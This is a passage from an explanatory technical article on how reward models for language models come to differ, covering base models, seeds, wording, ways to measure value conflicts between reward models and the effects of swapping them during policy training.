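More labels might eventually overwrite those leanings. Christian and colleagues tested this by training their own reward models on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same training settings and one of two non-overlapping datasets. These were Skywork, with about 77,000 preference pairs, and Unified Feedback, with about 850,000, from which they took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000. They saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps and ran exhaustive token search on it.

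On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start of training. The labels narrowed it over the first 4,000 steps, about a third of training, but it stopped narrowing before it closed. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "compromises" higher and "decision" lower.

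The source of the data made little difference to the gap between Llama and Gemma at the end of training. The quantity mattered more, and the researchers estimate that reducing the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Few annotator pools produce that many. Ali and colleagues had about 5,500 ratings of each quality from all their participants combined, so much of the ranking from a reward model trained on one group's share could come from the base model.

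Two further results suggest that even 100,000 pairs may not be enough:

- Reward models that other researchers had built on Llama and Gemma still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Those researchers used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved its leanings too.
- In an exploratory test with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models did not close even with the largest dataset. On the Skywork data it seemed to widen.

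The training method in the main experiment may also have helped the base models' leanings survive. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They did not compare it with training all the weights, so the 100,000 figure may not be a general threshold.

The experiment was not designed to test whether annotators matter, so the small effect of data source doesn't show that they hardly matter. Skywork and Unified Feedback both compile earlier public datasets and mix labels from people with labels produced by AI models. Neither represents one pool of annotators, and they were not chosen for disagreement between their annotators about freedom and love. Mixing many sources could also have averaged out disagreements within each dataset. The comparison over the course of training used a single question about the greatest thing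 ever, and few annotators would have compared answers to anything like it. Two datasets could produce similar rankings of "freedom" and "love" but opposite rankings of a frank reply and a gentle one.

Comparing finished reward models can overstate or understate how much their annotators disagree, because the base model also affects the result. Two developers who use different base models may get different reward models even though their annotators agree. If they use the same base model and have few labels, its biases may make the reward models look alike even though their annotators disagree.

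### Chance and wording

Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) studied how much the scores can vary when the data and settings stay the same. They first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine more scoring layers, or "heads", froze the rest of the model and trained all ten heads on the same pairs.

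The heads gave noticeably different scores to the same answers. On four sets of RewardBench questions, the variance across heads ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, as large as the gap between the frank and gentle replies in the café example. Since only score differences affect preferences, the researchers also measured the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. This gap varied substantially across heads too.

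Banerjee and colleagues take this as genuine disagreement about preferences. The annotators certainly did not cause it, but its size is hard to generalize to other reward models. The ten heads share one frozen model, whereas ten complete training runs could also differ in how they represent the text. On the other hand, the heads trained for only half a pass through the data. Each head is a linear formula, and with long enough training on the same frozen model they should all approach the same solution, so some of the variation may come from their random starting values. The variances also don't show how often two heads ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders. If the average gap between two answers' scores is 10 points, a standard deviation of 2 will almost never reverse their order.

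Changing the wording of an answer can reverse a preference even within a single reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports two tests of this on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The researchers began with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked in the same order as the crowdworkers. In the first test, they identified the five tokens in each answer that most affected the scores and had GPT-4o reword those spots without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the order flipped, up to 15 times. In the second test, they kept the original answers but added a warning to the better one and a recommendation to the worse one.

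| Reward model | Agreed with crowdworkers at first | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-based | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

Each flip rate is a share of the pairs on which the reward model initially agreed with the crowdworkers. The researchers searched for changes that would cause a flip, so the rates do not estimate the effect of ordinary rewording. All three reward models initially agreed with the crowdworkers on fewer than two thirds of the pairs, so many of the score gaps were probably small and easy to reverse.

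Some of the changes may also not have been harmless. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer originally observed that the user seems to drink to calm down, and the reworded version opens with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is much the same, but an annotator who cares about tact could reasonably like the new version less. The added sentences are even less clearly harmless, since a reader might well trust an answer less after a warning that it may be harmful.

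Even so, a reward model that changes its ranking when a few phrases change is responding to something other than the advice itself. This matters when preference datasets do not overlap, because their answers often come from different language models that phrase things differently. Suppose frank answers tend to be short in one dataset but long and full of figures in another. Even if the same annotators labeled both datasets and preferred frankness every time, one reward model might learn to reward brevity and the other to reward length. The two would then disagree about a short, frank reply to the café owner.

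### Isolating the annotators' share

Of these causes of differences between reward models, the base model has the strongest evidence. Christian and colleagues changed the base model while keeping the data and settings fixed, and found the same contrast in the language models before any preference training. The evidence on annotators shows that they can change a policy by a few points, but it does not examine reward models and comes from one sample of raters. Chance and wording clearly affect scores too, but the figures for chance come from a partial retraining and those for wording from a deliberate search for failures. The four effects are also measured in different units, from hundredths of a toxicity scale to ranks of single words, so there is no sound way to say how much larger one is than another.

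To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers could have two pools of annotators each label the same full set of prompts and answers under the same instructions. They would then train reward models on each pool's labels, using the same base model and settings, and repeat each training run with several random seeds. Finally, they would score a fresh set of answers with every reward model and count how often two models rank a pair of answers in opposite order.

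The best baseline for the count of disagreements between reward models comes from randomly dividing each annotator pool in half and training a model on each half's labels. Models from the same pool would differ through chance and ordinary disagreement among similar people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they prefer opposite answers on 12 percent of pairs, while models from different pools do so on 18 percent. The difference between the pools would then account for about 6 percentage points of disagreement, and a researcher who attributed all 18 percent to it would overstate its effect threefold. Each half must contain the same number of labels, since reward models trained on fewer labels will probably vary more and stay closer to the base model.

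Repeating the experiment on a second base model would show whether the 6 points depend on the choice of base model. Rewording the test answers would show whether the pools' models score them differently because of the advice or its phrasing. Neither test would show whether the pools labelled the answers differently because of their values or because they read the instructions differently.

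## How can value differences between reward models be measured?

The difference between two reward models' scores for the same answer is meaningless, because each model has its own zero point and unit.

The zero point can even change from prompt to prompt, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add 10 points to every answer about cafés and nothing to answers about tax, and it would fit its labels equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless, since the lowest score may simply come from the model that adds the smallest constant. They added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Someone comparing finished reward models can instead subtract each model's average score for a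 prompt from its scores on that prompt.

The unit of a reward model's score depends partly on how consistently the annotators labelled. If 88 out of 100 annotators choose the frank café reply over the gentle one, the best-fitting score difference is 2.0. If 70 out of 100 do, it is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The second pool may value frankness just as much but label more carelessly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the usual training method learns only a score and ignores variation in how people evaluate answers. Carelessness and indifference therefore both shrink the score difference. The length of training also affects it.

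The scale of a reward model's scores matters only for some uses. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and best-of-n sampling picks the same answer if the ranking is the same, however far apart the scores are. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, so the policy moves further from its starting model even though the ranking is unchanged.

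### Three measures on a small table

Suppose the two invented reward models from the café example also score three replies to "How many grams are in an ounce?"

| Prompt | Reply | Frankness-trained model | Tact-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Frank | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Café | Compromise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Café | Gentle | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Ounce | Correct, with working | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Ounce | Correct, number only | 8.5 | 8.0 |
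| Ounce | Wrong | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The conflict rate is the share of same-prompt answer pairs on which the two models prefer opposite answers. The models disagree on all three café pairs and one of the three ounce pairs, so the conflict rate is 4/6, or 67 percent.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. It is −1 for the café prompt and 0.33 for the ounce prompt, for an average of −0.33. When there are no ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the conflict rate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) computes tau from rankings of 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, then averages over the prompts. When Christian and colleagues had leading reward models rank everyday things such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread", the average tau between two models was 0.55, which corresponds to a conflict rate of about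 22 percent.

The third measure is the Pearson correlation, which also takes account of the size of the gaps between scores. Across all six rows it is 0.93, but this overstates the agreement because it mostly reflects both models giving higher scores to every answer about ounces. After subtracting each model's average for each prompt, the correlation falls to 0.22. It stays positive even though the models disagree on most pairs, because both put the wrong answer about ounces far below the other two, and large gaps count for more.

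The conflict rate suits DPO, where only the order of two answers matters. The centred correlation is more informative for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores matter as well. For best-of-n sampling, the most relevant measure is how often two models choose the same winner. Models can choose different winners even when they perform equally well on a test set. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a small language model that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. On dialogue and summarisation data, the reward models' accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, yet two reward models built on different copies chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

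### EPIC and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already studied how to compare reward functions for mazes and simulated robots. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which behaviour they favour. It assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on future reward. A robot might earn a bonus for approaching the exit and lose it for backing away, so it gains nothing by walking in circles.

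*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by potential shaping or by multiplying a reward function by a positive number. EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form in which any potential shaping cancels. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

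Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward lost by following the policy that is best for the other reward function. The guarantee requires the coverage distribution to include the steps those policies take. A large distance does not imply high regret, since two reward functions can be far apart and still lead to equally good policies. They also showed that a simpler method, correlating the total reward of whole episodes, fails when episodes start in different states. Reward shaping at the starting states can push the distance between any two reward functions towards 0 or towards 1. A chatbot's prompts are its starting states, and the misleading correlation of 0.93 in the table is an example of the same failure.

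In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proposed Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, a family of distances that ignore shaping, scale and one more harmless difference. When an action can lead to several next states, a reward function can shift reward from one of them to another without changing the action's average reward. STARC distances are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC has neither bound under that definition. Its guarantee measures the loss relative to the size of the reward function, and that size can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same reward.

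Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But distances estimated from samples can be far off. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself on a simulated robot arm. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite reward function was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the two correctly.

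Both distances only partly fit chatbots. The most natural translation treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the episode. There are then no next states to shift reward between, so potential shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. The only harmless differences are those constants and one overall scale, and correlation after centring already removes both. The theory therefore explains why centring is right but adds little to the calculation.

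The other translation treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, so no sample comes close to covering all possible answers. EPIC's standard form also averages over states and actions drawn independently, and most such combinations would be nonsense as text. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos argue that EPIC becomes unreliable when researchers can sample only a small share of the possible steps. They add that the best STARC distances need an estimate of future reward from every state, which can take about as much computation as the policy training these methods were meant to avoid.

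Neither distance measures differences in scale between reward models, but these differences affect a policy trained with a fixed β. A developer who uses reinforcement learning should therefore report the typical size of each model's score gaps alongside any scale-free measure.

The measured difference also depends on which answers are compared, as one of Gleave and colleagues' experiments suggests. They built a reward function called Mirage that matched the true one everywhere except near one spot, where its reward was too high. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 with steps sampled from random movement and almost zero with steps from an expert. It rose to 0.40 with a mixture of the two, in which some steps reached the spot. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly. Two reward models could likewise give similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to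 the unusual ones that a policy learns to write during training, so a comparison needs to include some of those answers as well.

### Naming the difference

A conflict rate of 20 percent could mean that two reward models weigh caution differently, or that one of them gives higher scores to answers with bullet points. To find out which, a researcher can write pairs of answers that favour different values and count how often each model scores each value's answer higher.

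Published methods for testing chatbots can supply the prompts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and used language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. It also generated versions slanted towards one value or the other. The final set has more than 410,000 scenarios. *Model vs. User* (2026) takes a narrower approach based on Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. It sets self-direction against security and universalism against power, in five contexts each. The café prompt would fit the first pair, since the user wants to shape their own working life but would have to give up a steady income.

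To test a reward model, the researcher must also write the answers, one for each side. The two should match in length, layout and accuracy, since annotators and reward models respond to all of these. Each pair should also appear in several wordings, because changing a few phrases can reverse a reward model's preference. If models from one pool choose the security answer in 70 of 100 such pairs and models from the other pool choose it in 45, the difference has a direction and a name. (These numbers are invented.)

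Hand-written pairs reveal only the conflicts that someone thought to look for. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for conflicts automatically. They had ten reward models score five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For every two models, they kept the ten answer pairs on which the models' score gaps differed most. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with the top reward model in 92 percent of that model's disagreements with the others, and with the bottom one in 25 percent.

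Those percentages measure how often each model won its disputes, not its accuracy. The ten figures average 50 percent, as they must if each dispute has one winner and one loser, so the bottom model may still be right about most ordinary pairs. The search also can't be used to estimate how often models conflict, because it selects for conflict. And a single judge's verdict does little to settle a dispute about values. But reading the selected pairs would quickly show what two models disagree about. Luo and colleagues put the models on a common scale using each one's highest and lowest score over all prompts. A model with large prompt-specific constants has a wide range for that reason alone, so this rescaling shrinks its score gaps too much.

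Reward models also agree with people least on contested pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one large reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human scores over 500 items, but 0.11 over roughly the two thirds on which people disagreed most. A probe set containing only contested pairs would therefore exaggerate how poorly a reward model reflects its annotators.

### Comparing reward models with survey answers

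Opinion surveys offer another way to describe value differences, because they record what many groups of people think. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score every possible answer to multiple-choice questions. Elle converted each model's scores into shares with a softmax, which divides exp(score) for each answer by the sum of exp(score) over all answers. Elle then compared these shares with how people had answered, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

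On questions derived from PRISM, the fit to all respondents ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for Pythia7B. Fit varied more between reward models than between demographic groups, but the order of the groups, from best to worst represented, was similar for most models. On OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American surveys, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

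One model, Ultra, lowers the average correlation to 0.67. The other six models have an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, while Ultra's average correlation with them is 0.05. The similarity is also weaker on PRISM, where the correlations ranged from 0.08 for the order of education groups to 0.66 for levels of English proficiency. Elle concludes that the pattern holds on both datasets, but the PRISM figures support this only weakly.

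The overall fit also depends on the scale of the scores. With the frankness-trained model's café scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, the softmax gives shares of 57, 35 and 8 percent. Tripling the scores keeps the order but changes the shares to 82, 18 and less than 1 percent. When the public is divided, a model with small score gaps will match the survey results more closely than a model with the same preferences and large gaps. Some of the range from 0.732 to 0.930 may therefore reflect the size of the score gaps rather than differences in opinion. This might also explain part of the shared order of groups, since any flat distribution more easily matches a group whose members are more evenly divided. Rescaling every model to the same typical gap before applying the softmax would test both possibilities.

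Elle's reward models also differ in base model, training data and size, so the study can't show that annotators caused their differences. A high score for a survey answer such as "a somewhat good thing" is also only indirect evidence of how a model would rank two pieces of advice.

### A protocol for datasets that do not overlap

Suppose two companies each have a preference dataset, labelled by different people on different prompts, and want to know whether the annotators' values make the resulting reward models differ. They could proceed as follows:

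1. Build a common probe set that neither company uses for training. It should include a random sample of real prompts, to estimate the conflict rate, as well as value pairs and some answers from trained policies.
2. Have both pools relabel the same sample of items under the same instructions, with several people from each pool per item. This measures the human disagreement directly, including disagreement within each pool.
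3. Train several reward models per pool, changing only the labels and the random seed, and compare conflict rates on the probe set within and between pools.

The seeds matter because training noise varies a lot between set-ups. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how strongly language models favoured one party's positions after training, and repeated each run with three seeds. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds and reported a variation of only 0.011 in its overall benchmark score, but 0.072 on the benchmark's "ties" category, which the paper treats as a test of subtle preferences. The "ties" variation fell to 0.008 when a single seed was rerun, so nearly all of it came from the random choices in training. A developer therefore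 can't rely on a noise estimate from another set-up, or use one from easy questions to judge differences on subtle ones.

These steps still don't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the annotators. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the same annotators can produce different reward models if they label different answers. If people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the dataset contains. For example, suppose 90 percent of people prefer A to B, 90 percent prefer B to C, but only 60 percent prefer A to C. From the first two pairs, the formula would predict 99 percent for the third, so no set of scores fits all three. The trained scores therefore depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

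A crossed design separates the two influences by having each pool label both sets of prompts and answers:

| | Company 1's prompts | Company 2's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | Existing labels | New labels |
| Pool B | New labels | Existing labels |

Each column compares the pools on the same prompts, and each row compares the prompts with the same people. The two companies' existing data fill only one diagonal, where both the pool and the prompts change. If the pools' models differ in one column but not in the other, the pools disagree only about the kinds of question in that column. The new labels are expensive because training needs far more of them than the small relabelled sample in step 2. Companies that can afford only the small sample can still compare the people directly, but not the reward models that crossing pools and prompts would produce.

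### What educational testing adds

Testing agencies have a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of an exam, because a higher average could mean stronger students or an easier version. They include some of the same questions in both versions to tell the two explanations apart, a method called common-item linking. The items that both pools relabel serve the same purpose. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) warns that when scores on the common questions are noisy, they may not fully correct for differences between groups. Noise matters here too, because annotators often contradict themselves. The probe set is less of a problem because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) observes, every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible for students.

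Items that both reward models score can also be used to put their scores in the same unit. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult benchmark questions were for language models in different languages. It aligned the difficulty scales using the quarter of questions whose rank varied least between languages, then tested which of the remaining questions had shifted in difficulty. Someone comparing reward models could align them on pairs in which one answer contains a plain factual error. If the average score gap on those pairs is 4 points in one model and 2 in the other, doubling the second model's scores makes the units match. If the models still differ in the gap they give between a frank answer and a gentle one, that may reflect a difference in values.

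The choice of common items can decide the result. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026), a plan for comparing political sentiment across social media platforms, specifies in advance that the researchers will drop the common item that behaves most differently between platforms, recalculate, and repeat until no item exceeds a threshold. They will also report how much the result changes when they leave out each item in turn. An exam item that behaves differently between groups is usually faulty, but when comparing reward models, that difference may be what the researcher wants to find. Dropping such items from the whole comparison, rather than only from the alignment, would then remove the finding.

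The same plan distinguishes linking from equating, a stricter procedure that adjusts scores so they can be used interchangeably. Aligning two reward models' units is only linking. One model would still rank the frank reply first and the other would rank it last.

### A worked case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers train three reward models on pool A's labels and three on pool B's, changing only the random seed within each pool. This gives 6 pairs of models from the same pool and 9 from different pools. On the random part of the probe set, models from the same pool conflict on an average of 12 percent of answer pairs, and models from different pools conflict on an average of 20 percent.

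The excess of 8 percentage points means that replacing a pool A model with a pool B model reverses the ranking of about 8 more answer pairs in every 100 than replacing it with another pool A model would.

The 8 points slightly understate how often the pools' typical preferences differ. Suppose that each pool has a typical order for every answer pair, and that training noise reverses it equally often on all pairs, independently in each model. Where the two pools' typical orders agree, models from different pools conflict 12 percent of the time. Where the typical orders differ, noise sometimes brings two models into agreement by accident, so they conflict 88 percent of the time. If d is the share of pairs on which the typical orders differ, then

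0.12 × (1 − d) + 0.88 × d = 0.20

which gives d ≈ 10.5 percent.

Even so, the result doesn't show that the pools hold different values. All three models from a pool learned from the same labels, so the 12 percent includes training noise but not the variation due to which people the developer happened to hire. If models trained on separate halves of each pool conflicted on 17 percent of pairs, the difference between pools would account for only 3 of the 20 points. Using more seeds would make it more certain that the two sets of labels produce different models, but it wouldn't show whether that difference comes from the pools or from the particular people hired.

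Six models are also very few, and the 15 comparisons between them are not independent, because each model appears in five. A simple check is to regroup the models at random and see how often the excess is at least as large. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if the true grouping gives the largest excess, there is a 1 in 10 chance of that happening by luck. With four models per pool there are 35 ways, and the chance falls to about 3 percent.

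If the companies used only their existing data, the 8 points could also come from the prompts, and even with the crossed design, the companies could not distinguish different values from different readings of the instructions.

The average also doesn't show where the conflicts occur. The 8 points could be spread over many topics, mostly on pairs where both answers are about equally good. Or the two pools' models could agree on nearly everything except advice about money and health, where they rank most of the frank–gentle pairs in opposite order. The conflict rate would be the same in both cases, but only the value pairs would show that swapping models changes the advice someone gets about their café.

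## What does the language model learn when reward models are swapped?

Two developers can each use the frankness-trained and tact-trained reward models half the time and end up with very different chatbots. The outcome depends on whether they switch reward models during training or afterwards, and on whether training uses the reward models' scores or only their ranking of the replies. The percentages in the café example below are calculated from invented scores, not measured.

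### The café replies after training

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). Suppose the starting policy writes only the three café replies, each equally often, and β is 0.25. The frankness-trained reward model scores the frank, gentle and compromise replies 2.0, 0.0 and 1.5. Dividing by 0.25 gives 8, 0 and 6, and the exponentials of those numbers are about 2,981, 1 and 403. The best policy therefore writes the frank reply 88 percent of the time, the compromise 12 percent of the time and the gentle reply almost never. With the tact-trained reward model, the percentages for the frank and gentle replies are swapped.

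A developer who has trained one policy on each reward model could randomly assign each user to one of the policies. The developer could instead train a single policy on the mean of the two scores, which is 1.0 for the frank and gentle replies and 1.5 for the compromise.

| Policy | Frank | Gentle | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the frankness-trained model | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Trained on the tact-trained model | 0% | 88% | 12% |
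| Random alternation between those two | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Trained on the mean score | 11% | 11% | 79% |

Alternation averages the two policies' probabilities, so a reply can be common overall even if it is common under only one of them. Training on the mean score takes the square root of the two probabilities' product, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a reply needs a reasonable probability under both policies. The frank reply has a probability of 88 percent under one policy and 0.03 percent under the other, which gives under 2 percent before rescaling. The compromise has 12 percent under both, which gives 12 percent.

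A larger β narrows the difference. With β at 1, the model gives the compromise reply 35 percent of the time under alternation and 45 percent under the mean score. As β approaches zero, alternation approaches an even split between frank and gentle replies, while the mean score approaches a compromise every time.

The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy produces the compromise 1 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other answers, training on the mean score raises the compromise to only 7 percent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, states more generally that the base policy and the learned score together determine how far training raises an answer's probability.

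### Drawing a reward model at random during training

Suppose the developer trains one policy and tosses a coin at each prompt to decide which reward model scores the replies. The policy learns to compromise between frankness and gentleness, just as if it had trained on the mean score, rather than becoming frank half the time and gentle the other half.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, nudge the policy by an amount equal to

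score × gradient of the log-probability of the answer

averaged over the answers it writes. The score is only a multiplier, so averaging over the coin tosses gives the same result as using the mean score from the start. Single updates are noisier, but over many prompts they push in the same direction.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of two reward functions that contradict each other completely. They trained a very small language model that reads three integers and writes five more. The first function gives +1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if none do, and 0 for a mixture. The second reverses the sign. Every answer therefore has a mean reward of zero across the two functions, and ordinary policy-gradient training did not change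 the model's performance. Adding a bonus for varied answers did not help.

The café scores do not cancel completely, because both reward models give the compromise a fairly high score. Leading reward models also agree on most comparisons, so their scores are unlikely to cancel completely across all prompts. They could still do so on particular prompts where two values conflict and no reply satisfies both.

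GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a training objective, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), that keeps both kinds of answer. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and each reward function contributes only its highest score in the set. A policy does well if its sets tend to contain a good answer for every reward function. On the integer task, the policy learned to write each kind of answer about half the time.

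In the café example, ROSA with sets of two replies and no KL penalty would give 25 percent frank replies, 25 percent gentle ones and 50 percent compromises. Ordinary training without a penalty would give only compromises. Tossing a coin at each prompt can therefore produce either one kind of reply or a mix, depending on the training objective.

The same researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which gave a point only for a correct answer within its own length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, whereas ROSA covered all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. This test differs from the café example, where the frank and gentle replies give opposite advice, because a short proof and a long one can both be right. None of these reward functions came from human preferences either, so the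 experiments confirm how rewards combine but don't show how often real reward models cancel each other out.

### Standardised scores and conflict ratios

Many developers standardise the scores before using them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

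The subtraction removes any constant that a reward model adds to all answers to a prompt. The division gives a reward model with a small score gap between replies as much influence as one with a large gap. Suppose the policy writes two replies, and the frankness-trained model scores the first 0.1 higher while the tact-trained model scores the second 2.0 higher. Averaging the two models' scores puts the second reply ahead by 0.95. After the division, each model gives the reply it scored higher an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so random draws between the models cancel on average and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

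Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation can also help. If someone doubled all the tact-trained model's scores, a language model trained on the raw mean would give the frank reply less than 1 percent of the time, the gentle one 27 percent and the compromise 73 percent. Standardising each reward model's scores separately would undo the doubling.

A system that scores every answer with both reward models can add the raw scores and standardise the total, or standardise each model's scores and then add them. A developer who draws one reward model per prompt and standardises its scores gets the second result on average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GD2PO* that opposing advantages still cancel when each model's scores are standardised before they are added. To measure how often this can happen, they used a conflict ratio, which is the share of sampled answers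 that score above the group's average on one reward and below it on another.

The conflict ratio differs from the conflict rate, which counts pairs of answers. In a group with one of each café reply, the frankness-trained model scores the frank reply and the compromise above average, and the tact-trained model scores the gentle reply and the compromise above average. The conflict ratio is two thirds because the models place two of the three replies on opposite sides of the average, even though they rank all three pairs in opposite order.

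When Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and length, the conflicts faded early for some models and lasted longer or peaked later for others. The conflicts persisted throughout training when they trained models to be both useful and harmless.

Conflicts between rewards can fade even if the rewards have not come to agree. In the tool-calling task, the length reward ended up near its maximum for almost every answer. An answer with exactly average length reward has an advantage of zero, and the researchers count that as no conflict. A policy may also stop writing the answers on which reward models disagree.

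GD2PO, the method that gives the paper its title, leaves out answers with conflicting advantages and makes smaller updates on prompts with many such answers. A softer version leaves out only answers whose advantages mostly cancel. Both versions would keep only the compromise in the café group, so this filter would favour compromises even more strongly than the mean score does.

On the usefulness and harmlessness task, the stricter version raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5.70, compared with 5.60 for standardising each reward separately and 5.43 for standardising the total. A smaller Llama model reached 5.81 with the stricter version and 5.76 with either alternative. The same reward models guided the training and scored the results, so these gains show more effective optimisation but may not reflect what people would prefer. The two reward models also represent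 different aims rather than different annotator pools. A developer who swaps reward models would have to do extra work to apply the filter, because it needs every model's score for each answer.

### Mixing reward models within one prompt

Choosing a reward model separately for each reply causes a further problem, because two reward models' scores have different zero points. Suppose the tact-trained model adds 10 to every score, which doesn't change the ranking when it scores all the replies. If a coin toss decides which model scores each of the three café replies, and the user gets the reply with the highest score, any reply scored by the tact-trained model will beat any scored by the other model. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, the gentle reply is chosen in four, the frank reply in two and the compromise in two.

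In policy-gradient training where a fair coin picks the reward model, the extra 10 points raise every reply's expected score by 5, so the updates still favour the compromise on average. But the random 10-point jumps make score gaps of 2 or less hard to detect, so the policy would need far more samples to learn from those gaps.

If the choice of reward model depends on the reply itself, the error no longer averages out. A router that sends encouraging replies to the tact-trained model would give each of them 10 extra points, and the policy would learn to sound encouraging. Under Meta's rule for Llama 2, a reply's safety score can also decide which model supplies its reward. Both of Meta's models score from 0 to 1, which limits any such error. Using one reward model for all the replies being compared avoids the problem.

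### Choosing by topic

Many systems choose a reward model by the type of prompt. If the frankness-trained model scores all replies about careers and the tact-trained model scores all replies about relationships, their preferences don't cancel out. The policy learns to be frank 88 percent of the time about careers and gentle 88 percent of the time about relationships. Some developers may want this, but one who assumed the two models were interchangeable and divided the topics between them to save computing time would have accidentally taught the policy different priorities for each topic.

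The policy receives the prompt but not the category that determines which reward model is used, and some prompts fit two categories. For example, a user might write that they and their spouse are arguing about whether to put their savings into a café. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes such cases with an "effective reward", a weighted average of the reward models in which the weights depend on the text so far.

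If the frankness-trained model has weight w, the frank reply's effective reward is 2w, the gentle reply's is 2(1 − w) and the compromise's stays at 1.5. The frank reply overtakes the compromise at w = 0.75. Without a penalty, the best policy always compromises at w = 0.74 and is always frank at w = 0.76. Xu proves that reward maximisation generally produces such jumps. Whenever two answers tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best answer.

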